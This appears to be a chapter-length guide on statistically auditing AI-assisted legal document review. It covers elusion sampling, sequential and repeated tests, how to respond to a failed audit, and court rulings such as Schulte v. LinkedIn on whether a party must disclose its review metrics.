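| 457 | 9,330 | 380 | 83% |

Every row gives the same assurance, but the smallest sample may not mean the least work overall. The last few responsive documents are usually the hardest to find, and a team that has to find all 14 may read a huge number of irrelevant documents while looking for the last one.

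Lewis and colleagues measured this effort by simulating reviews of about 161,000 news stories. For each of nine topics, which varied in how common and difficult they were, they drew 100 random samples of each size. On one topic, which covered about 3% of the stories, the worst review with a sample of 14 ran for 759 batches and required 152,324 document readings, nearly the whole collection. The worst case for that topic required the fewest readings with a sample of 129. On another topic, the worst case with a sample of 14 required 14 times as many readings as with a sample of 30.

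The smallest sample required the least reading overall for stories about Algeria. Only 0.24% of the collection was about Algeria, so each relevant story in the sample meant reading about 410 others. The software also found all of these stories within 6,400 documents, so a larger sample could have prevented little unnecessary reading.

The costs would differ in a lawsuit, but the 95% guarantee is mathematical and doesn't depend on these simulations. It does require the lawyers to code the sample correctly. If the review must reach all 14 documents and a lawyer has wrongly marked one of them as responsive, the team could read almost everything before reaching it.

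The method also counts a document as found once somebody has read it, even if the reader wrongly rejects it. The active-learning review in the Redgrave study could therefore have passed this test with recall of 64%. The team can fix this by counting a sampled document as found only when the reviewers have also coded it responsive, although a careless team might then never reach the stopping point.

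### Allowing for more than one look

For a review that has already finished, the simplest safeguard is to fix the sample size in advance, test once and accept the result. A team that fails by three misses and then reads another 500 documents in the hope of a better average has given itself a second chance that the original calculation didn't allow for.

A team that expects to need several attempts can make each one harder to pass. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, explain how to divide the permitted risk of error among a planned number of tests. If the total risk is 5%, each of five tests can have a risk of 1%. A sample with no misses must then contain 459 documents to show that elusion is below 1%, compared with 299 for a single test. In a sample of 2,401 documents, under the stricter reading of the *James* limit,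 the maximum number of misses would fall from 58 to 52.

That is a modest change to allow five attempts, but it makes a good review more likely to fail each one. A review with a true elusion rate of 2% would pass a given test about 74% of the time instead of 93%. The team also has to choose the number of tests before it sees any results, so it can't add a fifth test after failing four.

The third option is to start with a small sample and enlarge it only if the result is unclear. Dimm designed a test like this for a recall target of 75%. The lawyer reads random documents from the whole collection until they have found 25 responsive ones, then counts how many of the 25 the review had produced.

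| Responsive documents sampled so far | Fail if the review produced | Pass if the review produced |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

If the count is between the two marks, the lawyer continues to the next row. Dimm chose the marks so that, across all five stages, a review with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and one with recall above 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. If true recall is 90%, the lawyer needs to find about 50 responsive documents on average, which means drawing roughly 1,000 random documents at 4.9% richness. At 75% recall, the average rises to 272 responsive documents, or about 5,600 random draws.

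This rewards a better review, since the audit takes less work as recall rises above the target. But when the target is 75%, a review with exactly that recall passes only about half the time, so Dimm suggests setting the target at 70% if 75% recall is good enough. US states use a simpler version to check their reports on benefits. According to *1205-0431 Supporting Statement, Part B*, they evaluate 30 or 60 cases first, and evaluate the full sample of 100 or 200 only if the first result is inconclusive.

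Dimm's test suits a finished review that is probably well above or well below the target. It doesn't suit a team that expects to change its prompt between stages, because the earlier counts would come from a review done with the old prompt. That team needs separate audits with stricter pass marks.

### What to do after a failed audit

Suppose an audit samples 2,401 of 90,000 cleared documents and finds 60 misses, so elusion is 2.5%. That implies about 2,250 misses among all the cleared documents, and recall of 64% if the review found 4,000 responsive documents. Moving the 60 misses to the flagged pile would barely help, because about 2,190 others would remain.

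The team should first work out why the AI cleared each of the 60, because different causes call for different searches and repairs.

| Cause | Where to look for related misses | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt left out a topic or name | Search the cleared pile for that topic or name | Add it to the prompt |
| The AI misread a type of document | Find other documents from the same template or sender | Clarify the instruction and test it on several of them |
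| The AI received missing or garbled text | List files with little text, failed OCR or cut-off endings | Extract the text again, or have people read the files |
| The document was close to the cut-off | Read other documents with similar scores | Lower the cut-off |
| The auditor and the prompt's author disagree about what is responsive | Find documents that raise the same question | Settle the definition before changing anything |

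The sample also shows whether a search for related misses has found enough. If 30 of the 60 misses mention a project code name that the prompt left out, the cleared pile probably contains about 1,125 such documents, and almost certainly more than 700. If a search for the code name finds only 200, people were probably also using another name for the project.

Oehrle points out in *Retrospective and Prospective Statistical Sampling in Legal Discovery* that using a sample to improve a review depends on knowing how the system classified the documents. Generative tools can explain each answer, but Ahmadia and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. It's safer to treat the explanation as a guess and test it by changing the relevant line of the prompt and seeing whether the labels on similar documents change.

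After making its repairs, the team should run the new prompt on the whole collection, including the documents the AI flagged last time, because a change that catches the code name might make the AI clear something else. The team then draws a new random sample from the documents the AI cleared this time and gives it to an auditor who doesn't know what has changed.

The team can't use the old sample to certify the repaired review, because it used that sample to design the repairs. In the extreme case, a lawyer could write a prompt that describes the 60 missed documents one by one. The AI would then get the old sample entirely right while still missing nearly all of the other 2,190. Ordinary repairs have a milder version of this problem, since the team fixes only the errors it has seen. The old sample also came only from documents that the first prompt cleared, so it excludes any document that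 the first prompt flagged but the new one clears.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the rule strictly. Even a pass or fail result gives the team information, so if the team changes the review in response, it needs new documents to certify the result. The old answers are still useful for development, because the team can run every new prompt on those 2,401 documents and reject any that does worse, which takes no lawyer time.

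Ahmadia and colleagues recommend repeating the audit on "the affected population". After lowering the cut-off, the team could exclude documents that are now flagged from the new sample of cleared documents. But a prompt change can affect any document, so the new sample has to cover everything the new prompt cleared. Ahmadia and colleagues also advise recording the first result and the repairs, and argue that a production that failed, was repaired and then passed may be easier to defend than one that nobody tested. The record should include every failed attempt, because passing on the fifth try is weaker evidence than passing on the first.

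Sometimes further repairs would cost more than they are worth. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that the parties avoid promising a particular score in advance, or at least agree on how to change it for good reason. This flexibility is sensible when the collection turns out to be unusually difficult, but it also lets a party renegotiate after a bad result. The parties could limit that risk by agreeing at the start on what evidence would justify a change.

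### Auditing a review that never finishes

Some reviews never have a final set of documents to sample. In a long lawsuit, new documents may arrive every month, and a company might use AI to check incoming contracts indefinitely. Lewis and colleagues leave growing collections to future work, so their stopping rule doesn't establish how to audit them.

It is practical to sample every batch. Suppose the AI clears 9,000 documents a month and a lawyer reads a random 240 of them, which takes four or five hours. If one month's sample is clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.25% on elusion. If ten months in a row are clean, the combined sample of 2,400 lowers the upper bound on the average rate to about 0.125%.

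That average can hide a bad month. If elusion is 0.5% in nine months and 5% in the tenth, the average is still under 1%. But the tenth month's sample would contain about 12 misses, compared with one or two in a normal month. The team should therefore use the monthly counts to spot bad months and the combined count to estimate the overall rate.

A repeated audit also needs a sensible threshold for investigating. If each month had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten months would be 40%. Investigating only at five or more misses would lower that chance to about 7% when the true miss rate is 0.5%, and would still catch the bad month about 99% of the time.

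When the team pools results, it should weight each month by the number of documents the AI cleared, and pool only while the review stays the same. Ahmadia and colleagues say a new audit may be necessary if the prompt or the model changes, or if the documents become substantially different, as they might when a company buys a foreign subsidiary. Ten months of clean audits with the old model provide little evidence about the new one, so the team should start pooling again from zero. A larger sample from the first batch after a change would show sooner whether something had gone wrong.

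Vendors can update a model without making the change obvious to users. To catch such changes, a team can record the model version with every label and rerun the same few hundred documents each month. Generative tools vary slightly between runs, so a few changed labels would be normal, but a sudden jump in their number would be a reason to start a new audit.

As in a finished review, if the team checks repeatedly and publishes its elusion rate whenever the running total looks good, the published rate will be too low on average. The team can avoid this bias by fixing the reporting dates in advance or by using an anytime-valid confidence sequence, a series of ranges that allows for continual checking. These ranges are wider than ordinary ones, so they give a less precise estimate.

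### Using AI labels to read fewer documents

Some stopping rules don't use a separate random sample. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) describe one that stops after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every responsive document found, regardless of the recall target. The 2,399 comes from the same elusion calculation that gives 2,401 in *James*, and they call its popularity an "odd fixation".

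Yang and colleagues' own method uses the software's estimate of the probability that each document is responsive. If the probabilities for the 90,000 cleared documents add up to 270, the estimate is 270 misses. The method makes a similar estimate for the documents people have read, and combines the two to estimate recall. Yang and colleagues report that it met a range of recall targets and substantially reduced review costs.

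Estimating the number of misses by adding up the software's probabilities works only if those probabilities are accurate, so that about 10% of the documents given a 10% probability really are responsive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds exactly. The probabilities are most likely to be wrong for the misses that matter most in an audit. If the software has never learned about a topic, it will give responsive documents on that topic a probability near zero, and they will add almost nothing to the expected number of misses.

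Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, borrow a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. Several models search the collection, and the overlap between their finds is used to estimate how many relevant documents they all missed. In the standard version of Chao's formula, the estimate is the square of the number of documents found by exactly one model, divided by twice the number found by exactly two. If one model found 300 documents that no other model found, and exactly two models found another 150, the estimate would be 300² ÷ (2 × 150), or 300 missed documents. Bron and colleagues report good results in simulations on several datasets. But models tend to miss the same documents, so this method, like the two-model comparison described earlier, is likely to make recall look too high.

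These methods can help a team decide when to stop reviewing and start the audit, but they can't replace the audit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit that doesn't rely on assumptions about where the misses are requires a minimum amount of human reading. If a pile of 90,000 cleared documents has no misses, an audit that always passes such a pile must cover at least 95 of the documents on average to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 900 are misses. This is true even if the auditor reads every flagged document and uses each cleared document to choose the next. A simple random sample needs about 299, so choosing documents more cleverly could save at most about two thirds of the reading.

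AI labels can save more work when there are misses to count. Suppose a second model checks the 90,000 cleared documents and marks 2,000 as suspicious, and these contain 600 of the 900 misses. The other 88,000 contain the remaining 300. A lawyer who reads a random 400 of the suspicious documents and 2,001 of the rest, then weights the results by the size of each group, can estimate the number of misses to within about 240. A simple random sample of the same total size, 2,401 documents, would give a margin of about 350.

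Alternatively, the lawyer could keep the margin at 350 and read only about 1,100 documents. That would cut the reading by more than half, but the sample would include only about three misses from the 88,000 unsuspicious documents, each representing nearly 100 misses. The usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable with so few, so the team would be wise to make a smaller cut.

The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is wrong, because the model's output affects only how heavily to sample each group. The estimate itself comes from the lawyer's answers. If the 2,000 documents the model flagged had no more misses than any others, the margin of error for a sample of 2,401 documents would grow only from about 350 to 380.

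## Who runs the audit and who sees it after Schulte v. LinkedIn

The party that used the AI normally also audits it and decides whether anyone else sees the results. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the plaintiffs asked a federal court to make LinkedIn share its figures, including its elusion rate. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in an order signed on 30 June 2026.

### The request and the refusal

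The plaintiffs subscribed to LinkedIn's paid service and say the company overcharged them by monopolising professional social networking. On 15 May, LinkedIn told them it would run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people and use aiR to filter out non-responsive documents. The searches left 204,444 documents for aiR to review. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn confirmed that aiR made the final decisions and people checked only samples, but declined to say more.

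Favro, in *“Search, Forward” with AI*, quotes the eight requests that the plaintiffs then put in a letter to the court.

| What the plaintiffs wanted to know | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| Recall, precision and elusion, with 95% intervals | How much the review missed, and how precise the estimate is |
| Richness and the size of the validation sample | Whether those figures are plausible |
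| Whether "borderline" documents counted as relevant | How far recall depends on the cut-off |
| Whether reviewers saw aiR's predictions while coding the sample | Whether the check was blind |
| How many people did the checking, and their job titles | Who the auditors were |
| The error rate, and what happened to documents aiR couldn't analyse | Whether unreadable files dropped out |
| How often human checkers withheld documents or reversed decisions | Whether people were overruling the AI |
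| Separate results for each batch, such as Slack or Google Drive | Whether a good average was hiding a bad batch |

Beeler gave two reasons for refusing, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length. The first was that LinkedIn had already complied with the parties' agreed order on electronic documents, which required a party only to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, and LinkedIn had disclosed it. The parties negotiated the order in 2023 and, according to Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), never tried to amend it to cover generative AI.

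Her other reason was that the plaintiffs wanted "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched its files rather than the facts of the dispute. Courts disfavour this because it rarely bears on who should win and is rarely worth the cost. A party can still get it by showing a "specific deficiency" in what the other side produced, but "mere speculation" isn't enough. The plaintiffs pointed only to the 204,444 documents that LinkedIn had put through aiR, and Beeler ruled that this number alone didn't justify an inquiry.

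She also refused to stop LinkedIn from using search strings before aiR. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow, and without the strings LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of files. She gave the two sides 21 days to discuss the strings. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* found no sign of a further order by early August.

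### What the order left undecided

Beeler did not decide whether LinkedIn's sampling was adequate, because she denied the request before any sample size or elusion rate was disclosed. She also did not decide whether aiR was accurate or whether the people checking the samples had to work blind. The plaintiffs never objected to AI making final decisions, so she did not decide whether it may do so when the other side objects. The order does not bind other courts.

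Commentators disagree about the ruling's significance. Favro describes it as a general endorsement of AI-assisted review. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) write in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that the court did not declare that it was approving the use of AI. Their account is more accurate, but they add that LinkedIn's process, including its sampling and validation, made its use of aiR defensible. This gives the sampling too much weight, because LinkedIn got credit for telling the plaintiffs about the sampling, and nobody tested whether it worked.

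There doesn't seem to be a later ruling on whether a party must reveal the elusion rate of a generative review. In August, *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) called the position reassuring for producing parties "for now", and A&O Shearman was still citing *Schulte* in November. Another judge could easily have ruled differently. The next month, another magistrate judge in the same district ordered the sampling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, where the main sign of trouble was a responsiveness rate of about 10%, which is not obviously better evidence of a fault than LinkedIn's total.

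In England's closest equivalent, *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms*, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious. According to ComplexDiscovery, it declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review. The tribunal was comfortable with AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but LinkedIn wanted its software to do more than that.

### Should the other side see the figures?

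Producing parties argue that courts should let them choose how to search because they know their own files best, including which projects had code names, which systems held the data and which employees wrote about what. The lawyer who signs the response also certifies it under Rule 26(g) and risks sanctions if the inquiry was unreasonable. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, add that quality control runs through the whole workflow, so the requesting party should have to show a problem before it can demand separate metrics.

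There is also a practical argument against requiring disclosure. Each disclosed figure can start a new dispute about the sample size, the auditor or the importance of a particular miss. A party that had to hand over every audit might also decide it was safer not to run any.

Requesting parties reply that the evidence is in documents they can't see. ComplexDiscovery calls this an asymmetry, because only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion, yet the requesting party must find a specific gap before it can ask for the measurement. It can look for some gaps without seeing those documents. An email may reply to a message that isn't in the production, a key employee may have suspiciously few documents, or a third party may hold a letter that the producing party should have handed over. But this works only for misses that leave a trace. If the AI cleared a series of internal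 safety reports that nobody mentioned in an email, the other side would have no reason to suspect they existed.

A lawyer's certificate doesn't solve this problem. A lawyer could have honestly certified the active-learning review in the Redgrave study, because the review's own quality check showed 100% recall.

The producing parties' arguments are strong against an open-ended inquiry but much weaker against reporting a few results. LinkedIn knows its own files best, which is a good reason to let it choose its method but has little to do with whether it should report how well the method worked. In one paragraph, LinkedIn could have given its elusion rate and sample size and said whether the sample was reviewed blind, without revealing legal strategy or any irrelevant documents.

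For now, a requesting party's best chance of getting the figures is to negotiate for them at the start of the case, as the authors suing Cerebras did. Favro thinks older TAR rulings that stressed cooperation and disclosure, such as *Progressive v. Delaney* and *In re Valsartan*, could also persuade some courts.

### The special master in Deal Genius v. O2COOL

The requesting party did get the numbers in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, an Illinois patent case about fans worn around the neck, though the case involved search terms rather than AI. O2COOL complained that Deal Genius had not handed over all its relevant emails, and in September 2022 the court appointed Favro, who later wrote about *Schulte*, as special master. In January 2023 the parties agreed to an order that required Deal Genius to redo part of its search and then run an elusion test. Deal Genius had to disclose the sizes of the leftover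 pile and the sample, and the number of relevant documents it found.

Favro writes in *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that Deal Genius then read 2,397 of 590,706 leftover documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL proposed one more search of the leftover documents, which turned up 28 that Deal Genius itself judged relevant. O2COOL then proposed another search, which found 18 new documents, or 50 with their attachments and related emails. Deal Genius refused to review these, and Favro ordered it to.

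One of his reasons was that he doubted the elusion test, because its sample had contained none of the 28 documents. Sidley's summary of the case goes further and calls the test "clearly inadequate". The arithmetic doesn't support this. The sample covered about 0.4% of the pile, so even a perfect test had roughly an 89% chance of missing all 28. The 2,397 sampled documents included two that the review had missed, which implies about 490 in the whole pile, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 1,800, so finding another 28 is consistent with the test's result.

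Favro was right, however, that the 0.08% could mislead. Deal Genius had collected the complete mailboxes of two employees, although the court had ordered it to review only about four years of email. The pile therefore contained possibly hundreds of thousands of emails outside the scope of the case, which lowered the elusion rate without the review finding any more relevant documents. If 400,000 emails were out of scope, removing them would leave the same 490 misses among about 190,000 documents, an elusion rate of 0.26%. A sample of the same size would then contain about six misses instead of two. A team should remove out-of-range documents before it draws the sample, or an opponent may reasonably suspect that it left them in to improve the result.

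The order doesn't give the total number of relevant documents Deal Genius found, so nobody can calculate recall from it. With 490 misses, recall would be about 10% if Deal Genius had found only the 54 documents it produced after redoing the search, but 80% if it had found 2,000.

Favro supervised the test, but Deal Genius read its own sample, and Favro's order doesn't mention blind review. His supervision still made a difference, because O2COOL had missed its seven-day deadline for discussing the results and raised them only after he asked at a conference in April. If he hadn't asked, the 28 documents might have stayed among those set aside.

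### What government investigators ask for

Government investigators can often see more than the *Schulte* plaintiffs could. When the US antitrust agencies investigate a merger, they can send a "second request", a broad demand for documents that the companies must answer before completing the deal. A company that wants to close quickly has good reason to agree to the agencies' terms.

The Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice has a protocol for predictive coding, another name for the older kind of TAR. Once a company has finished training and checking its software, it draws five random samples from the documents that are neither responsive nor privileged. It removes any remaining privileged material from the samples, and the Division selects one or two. The company must also give the Division the confidence level and interval used to set the sample size. If each sample contained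 2,401 documents, reading all five for privilege would take 200 to 240 hours at the industry's average review speed, so this check is much more expensive than the one in *James*. The Division should choose its samples before reading any of them, since picking the worst of the five would make the review look worse than it was.

The protocol also guards against human overrides, which elusion tests often miss. The company can't use human reviewers or search terms to remove documents that the software has marked responsive, unless it is identifying privileged material or the Division agrees in writing.

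Katten's *TAR Transparency Required in New DOJ Model Second Request* describes similar terms in the Justice Department's standard demand. A company using TAR had to confirm that subject experts would review the training documents, provide recall, precision and confidence figures or an equivalent, and let the department review samples of what the software had excluded. In its August 2015 version, the FTC asked about the process but did not require the non-responsive documents. The agencies may have changed their wording since. None of this is a blind audit either, because the investigators know every document in the sample came from the excluded pile.

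Department of Justice staff also check a statistical sample of the documents their own review excluded as non-responsive, according to a privacy assessment of the department's review system. If they find responsive documents, they run a new model and test again. This is sensible as long as the department accounts for the repeated tests when it interprets the results.

Prosecutors sometimes ask for what Beeler refused to order. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that they often demand details of TAR protocols, question companies about their AI methods and occasionally insist that a company use generative AI before narrowing the documents with search terms. The firm objects that companies use AI to reduce the cost of discovery, not to widen its scope. The objection is fair for processing terabytes of extra files, but it doesn't apply to sampling a few thousand of the documents the search terms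 removed.

### Choosing the auditor

A party that wants a more independent audit has to pay more or let more people see its documents. The table is based on an assumed sample of 2,401 cleared documents and the reading costs worked out earlier for *James*.

| Auditor | Conflict of interest | Confidentiality cost | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that wrote the prompts | Marks its own work and shares the prompt's mistakes | None | About $4,400 to $5,300 at $110 an hour |
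| A separate team in the same firm | Has the same client, but no stake in the prompts | Very little | The same, plus time to learn the case |
| An outside expert | Depends on the party for payment, and perhaps for future work | One more organisation sees the files, and testimony can expose the expert's materials | About $20,000 to $24,000 at $500 an hour, plus time to learn the case and write a report |
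| The opponent | Gains from finding misses | The other side reads irrelevant documents | The opponent pays for the reading, and the producing party pays for a privilege check |
| A neutral, such as a special master | Little, if the court makes the appointment | A court order can limit who sees the files | Similar to an outside expert, and the parties may share it |

The team that wrote the prompts is a poor choice to run the audit, even if everyone on it is honest, because its members will probably overlook in the sample whatever they left out of the prompts. Using colleagues who didn't work on the prompts avoids much of this problem and costs little, so it should be the minimum for any audit that matters. These colleagues need a briefing on the document requests but shouldn't see the prompts until they have finished the audit.

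Letting the opponent read the sample replaces one bias with another. In the running example, true elusion is 1% and recall is 82%. A reader on the producing side who overlooks half the misses would report elusion of 0.5% and recall of 90%. An opponent's reader who catches every miss but also marks 2% of the irrelevant documents as responsive would report elusion of about 3% and recall of 60%. The opponent would also have read about 2,377 documents it had no right to receive, which could include salary details, unreleased products or embarrassing personal emails.

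An outside expert can judge the review without having worked on it, but a party should decide early whether that expert may have to testify. National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book* describes a September 2026 ruling in which a Nevada federal court protected an expert's ChatGPT prompts but required disclosure of the case summaries that ChatGPT had written for him. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) covers a ruling that required disclosure of prompts. The expert's team had used them to pick which documents she reviewed, and a district judge held that they were part of the basis for her opinions. An expert who testifies that an AI review was sound may therefore have to hand over the prompts and results she considered.

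There may also be few experts to choose from. Grossman, for example, has been both a court's special master and Uber's expert. Such experience is valuable, but each side will want to know whom an expert has worked for, including any software vendors.

The producing party could have a separate team read the sample blind while a neutral plants the known responsive documents and keeps the list of which documents came from which pile. The neutral would then read only the documents that the team marked as responsive or arguable, mixed with some that it didn't mark. Reading 43 marked documents, as in the earlier example, and 43 unmarked ones would take an afternoon at most. The opponent wouldn't see any irrelevant documents.

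Independence can't make up for a bad sampling frame. In the Irish insurance case, bringing in an independent reviewer barely improved the elusion test.

An audit will look more expensive as AI review gets cheaper. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who gave per-document prices for both AI and attorney review put AI in a lower price band. The survey had only 47 responses, but the direction of the difference is plausible. A lawyer takes just as long to read a sample of 2,401 documents whatever the software costs, so clients may be tempted to cut the audit even though the savings from AI review would easily pay for it.

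### Records for a later check

A party that doesn't have to share its audit now may have to defend it in a year's time, after the other side has found a gap. The eight questions in the *Schulte* letter are a good guide to what an outsider will ask. To answer them, the team should keep:

- the list of documents from which it drew the sample, with counts of what it collected, what search terms removed, what the software couldn't read, and what the AI flagged and cleared
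- the date of the draw, the software and the random seed (the starting number for the software's random choices), so that someone else can draw the same sample
- every version of the prompt, with its dates, the model version, the settings and the cut-off
- the AI's label and rationale for each sampled document
- the auditor's name, role in the case and instructions, and a picture of what the screen showed during the review
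- the auditor's original answers, and any later changes with the reasons for them
- the planted documents and how many of them the auditor found
- the raw counts behind every percentage
- every earlier audit of the same review, including the ones it failed.

An outsider with these records and the original files could redraw the sample, give it to a new reader and recalculate the result. To prove later that nobody has altered the auditor's answers, the team can send the other side a hash of the locked file on the day the audit ends. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. It doesn't reveal the answers, but changing even one would produce a different code.

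The team should save all this itself, because the software may not. National Law Review's *The Next eDiscovery Challenge* points out that an outside provider may hold the prompts, outputs and logs, and that they may be deleted automatically. ComplexDiscovery reports that, according to Relativity's documentation, the service running aiR's language model retains no document data. Rerunning the prompt later is a poor substitute, since the vendor may have changed the model.

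A team that keeps records of its audit doesn't always have to hand them over. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) describes an agreed order from November 2026 in *Air-Evac v. Aetna*, a Connecticut case. The order treats prompts, outputs, logs and settings as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side normally can't demand. The court can still order disclosure for good cause, and the usual rules for expert witnesses still apply. Because the parties agreed to these terms, the order doesn't establish that AI records generally have this protection. A careful team will therefore keep the counts, the sample list and the auditor's answers in a separate file from the lawyers' notes on strategy, so that it can release that file without the notes.
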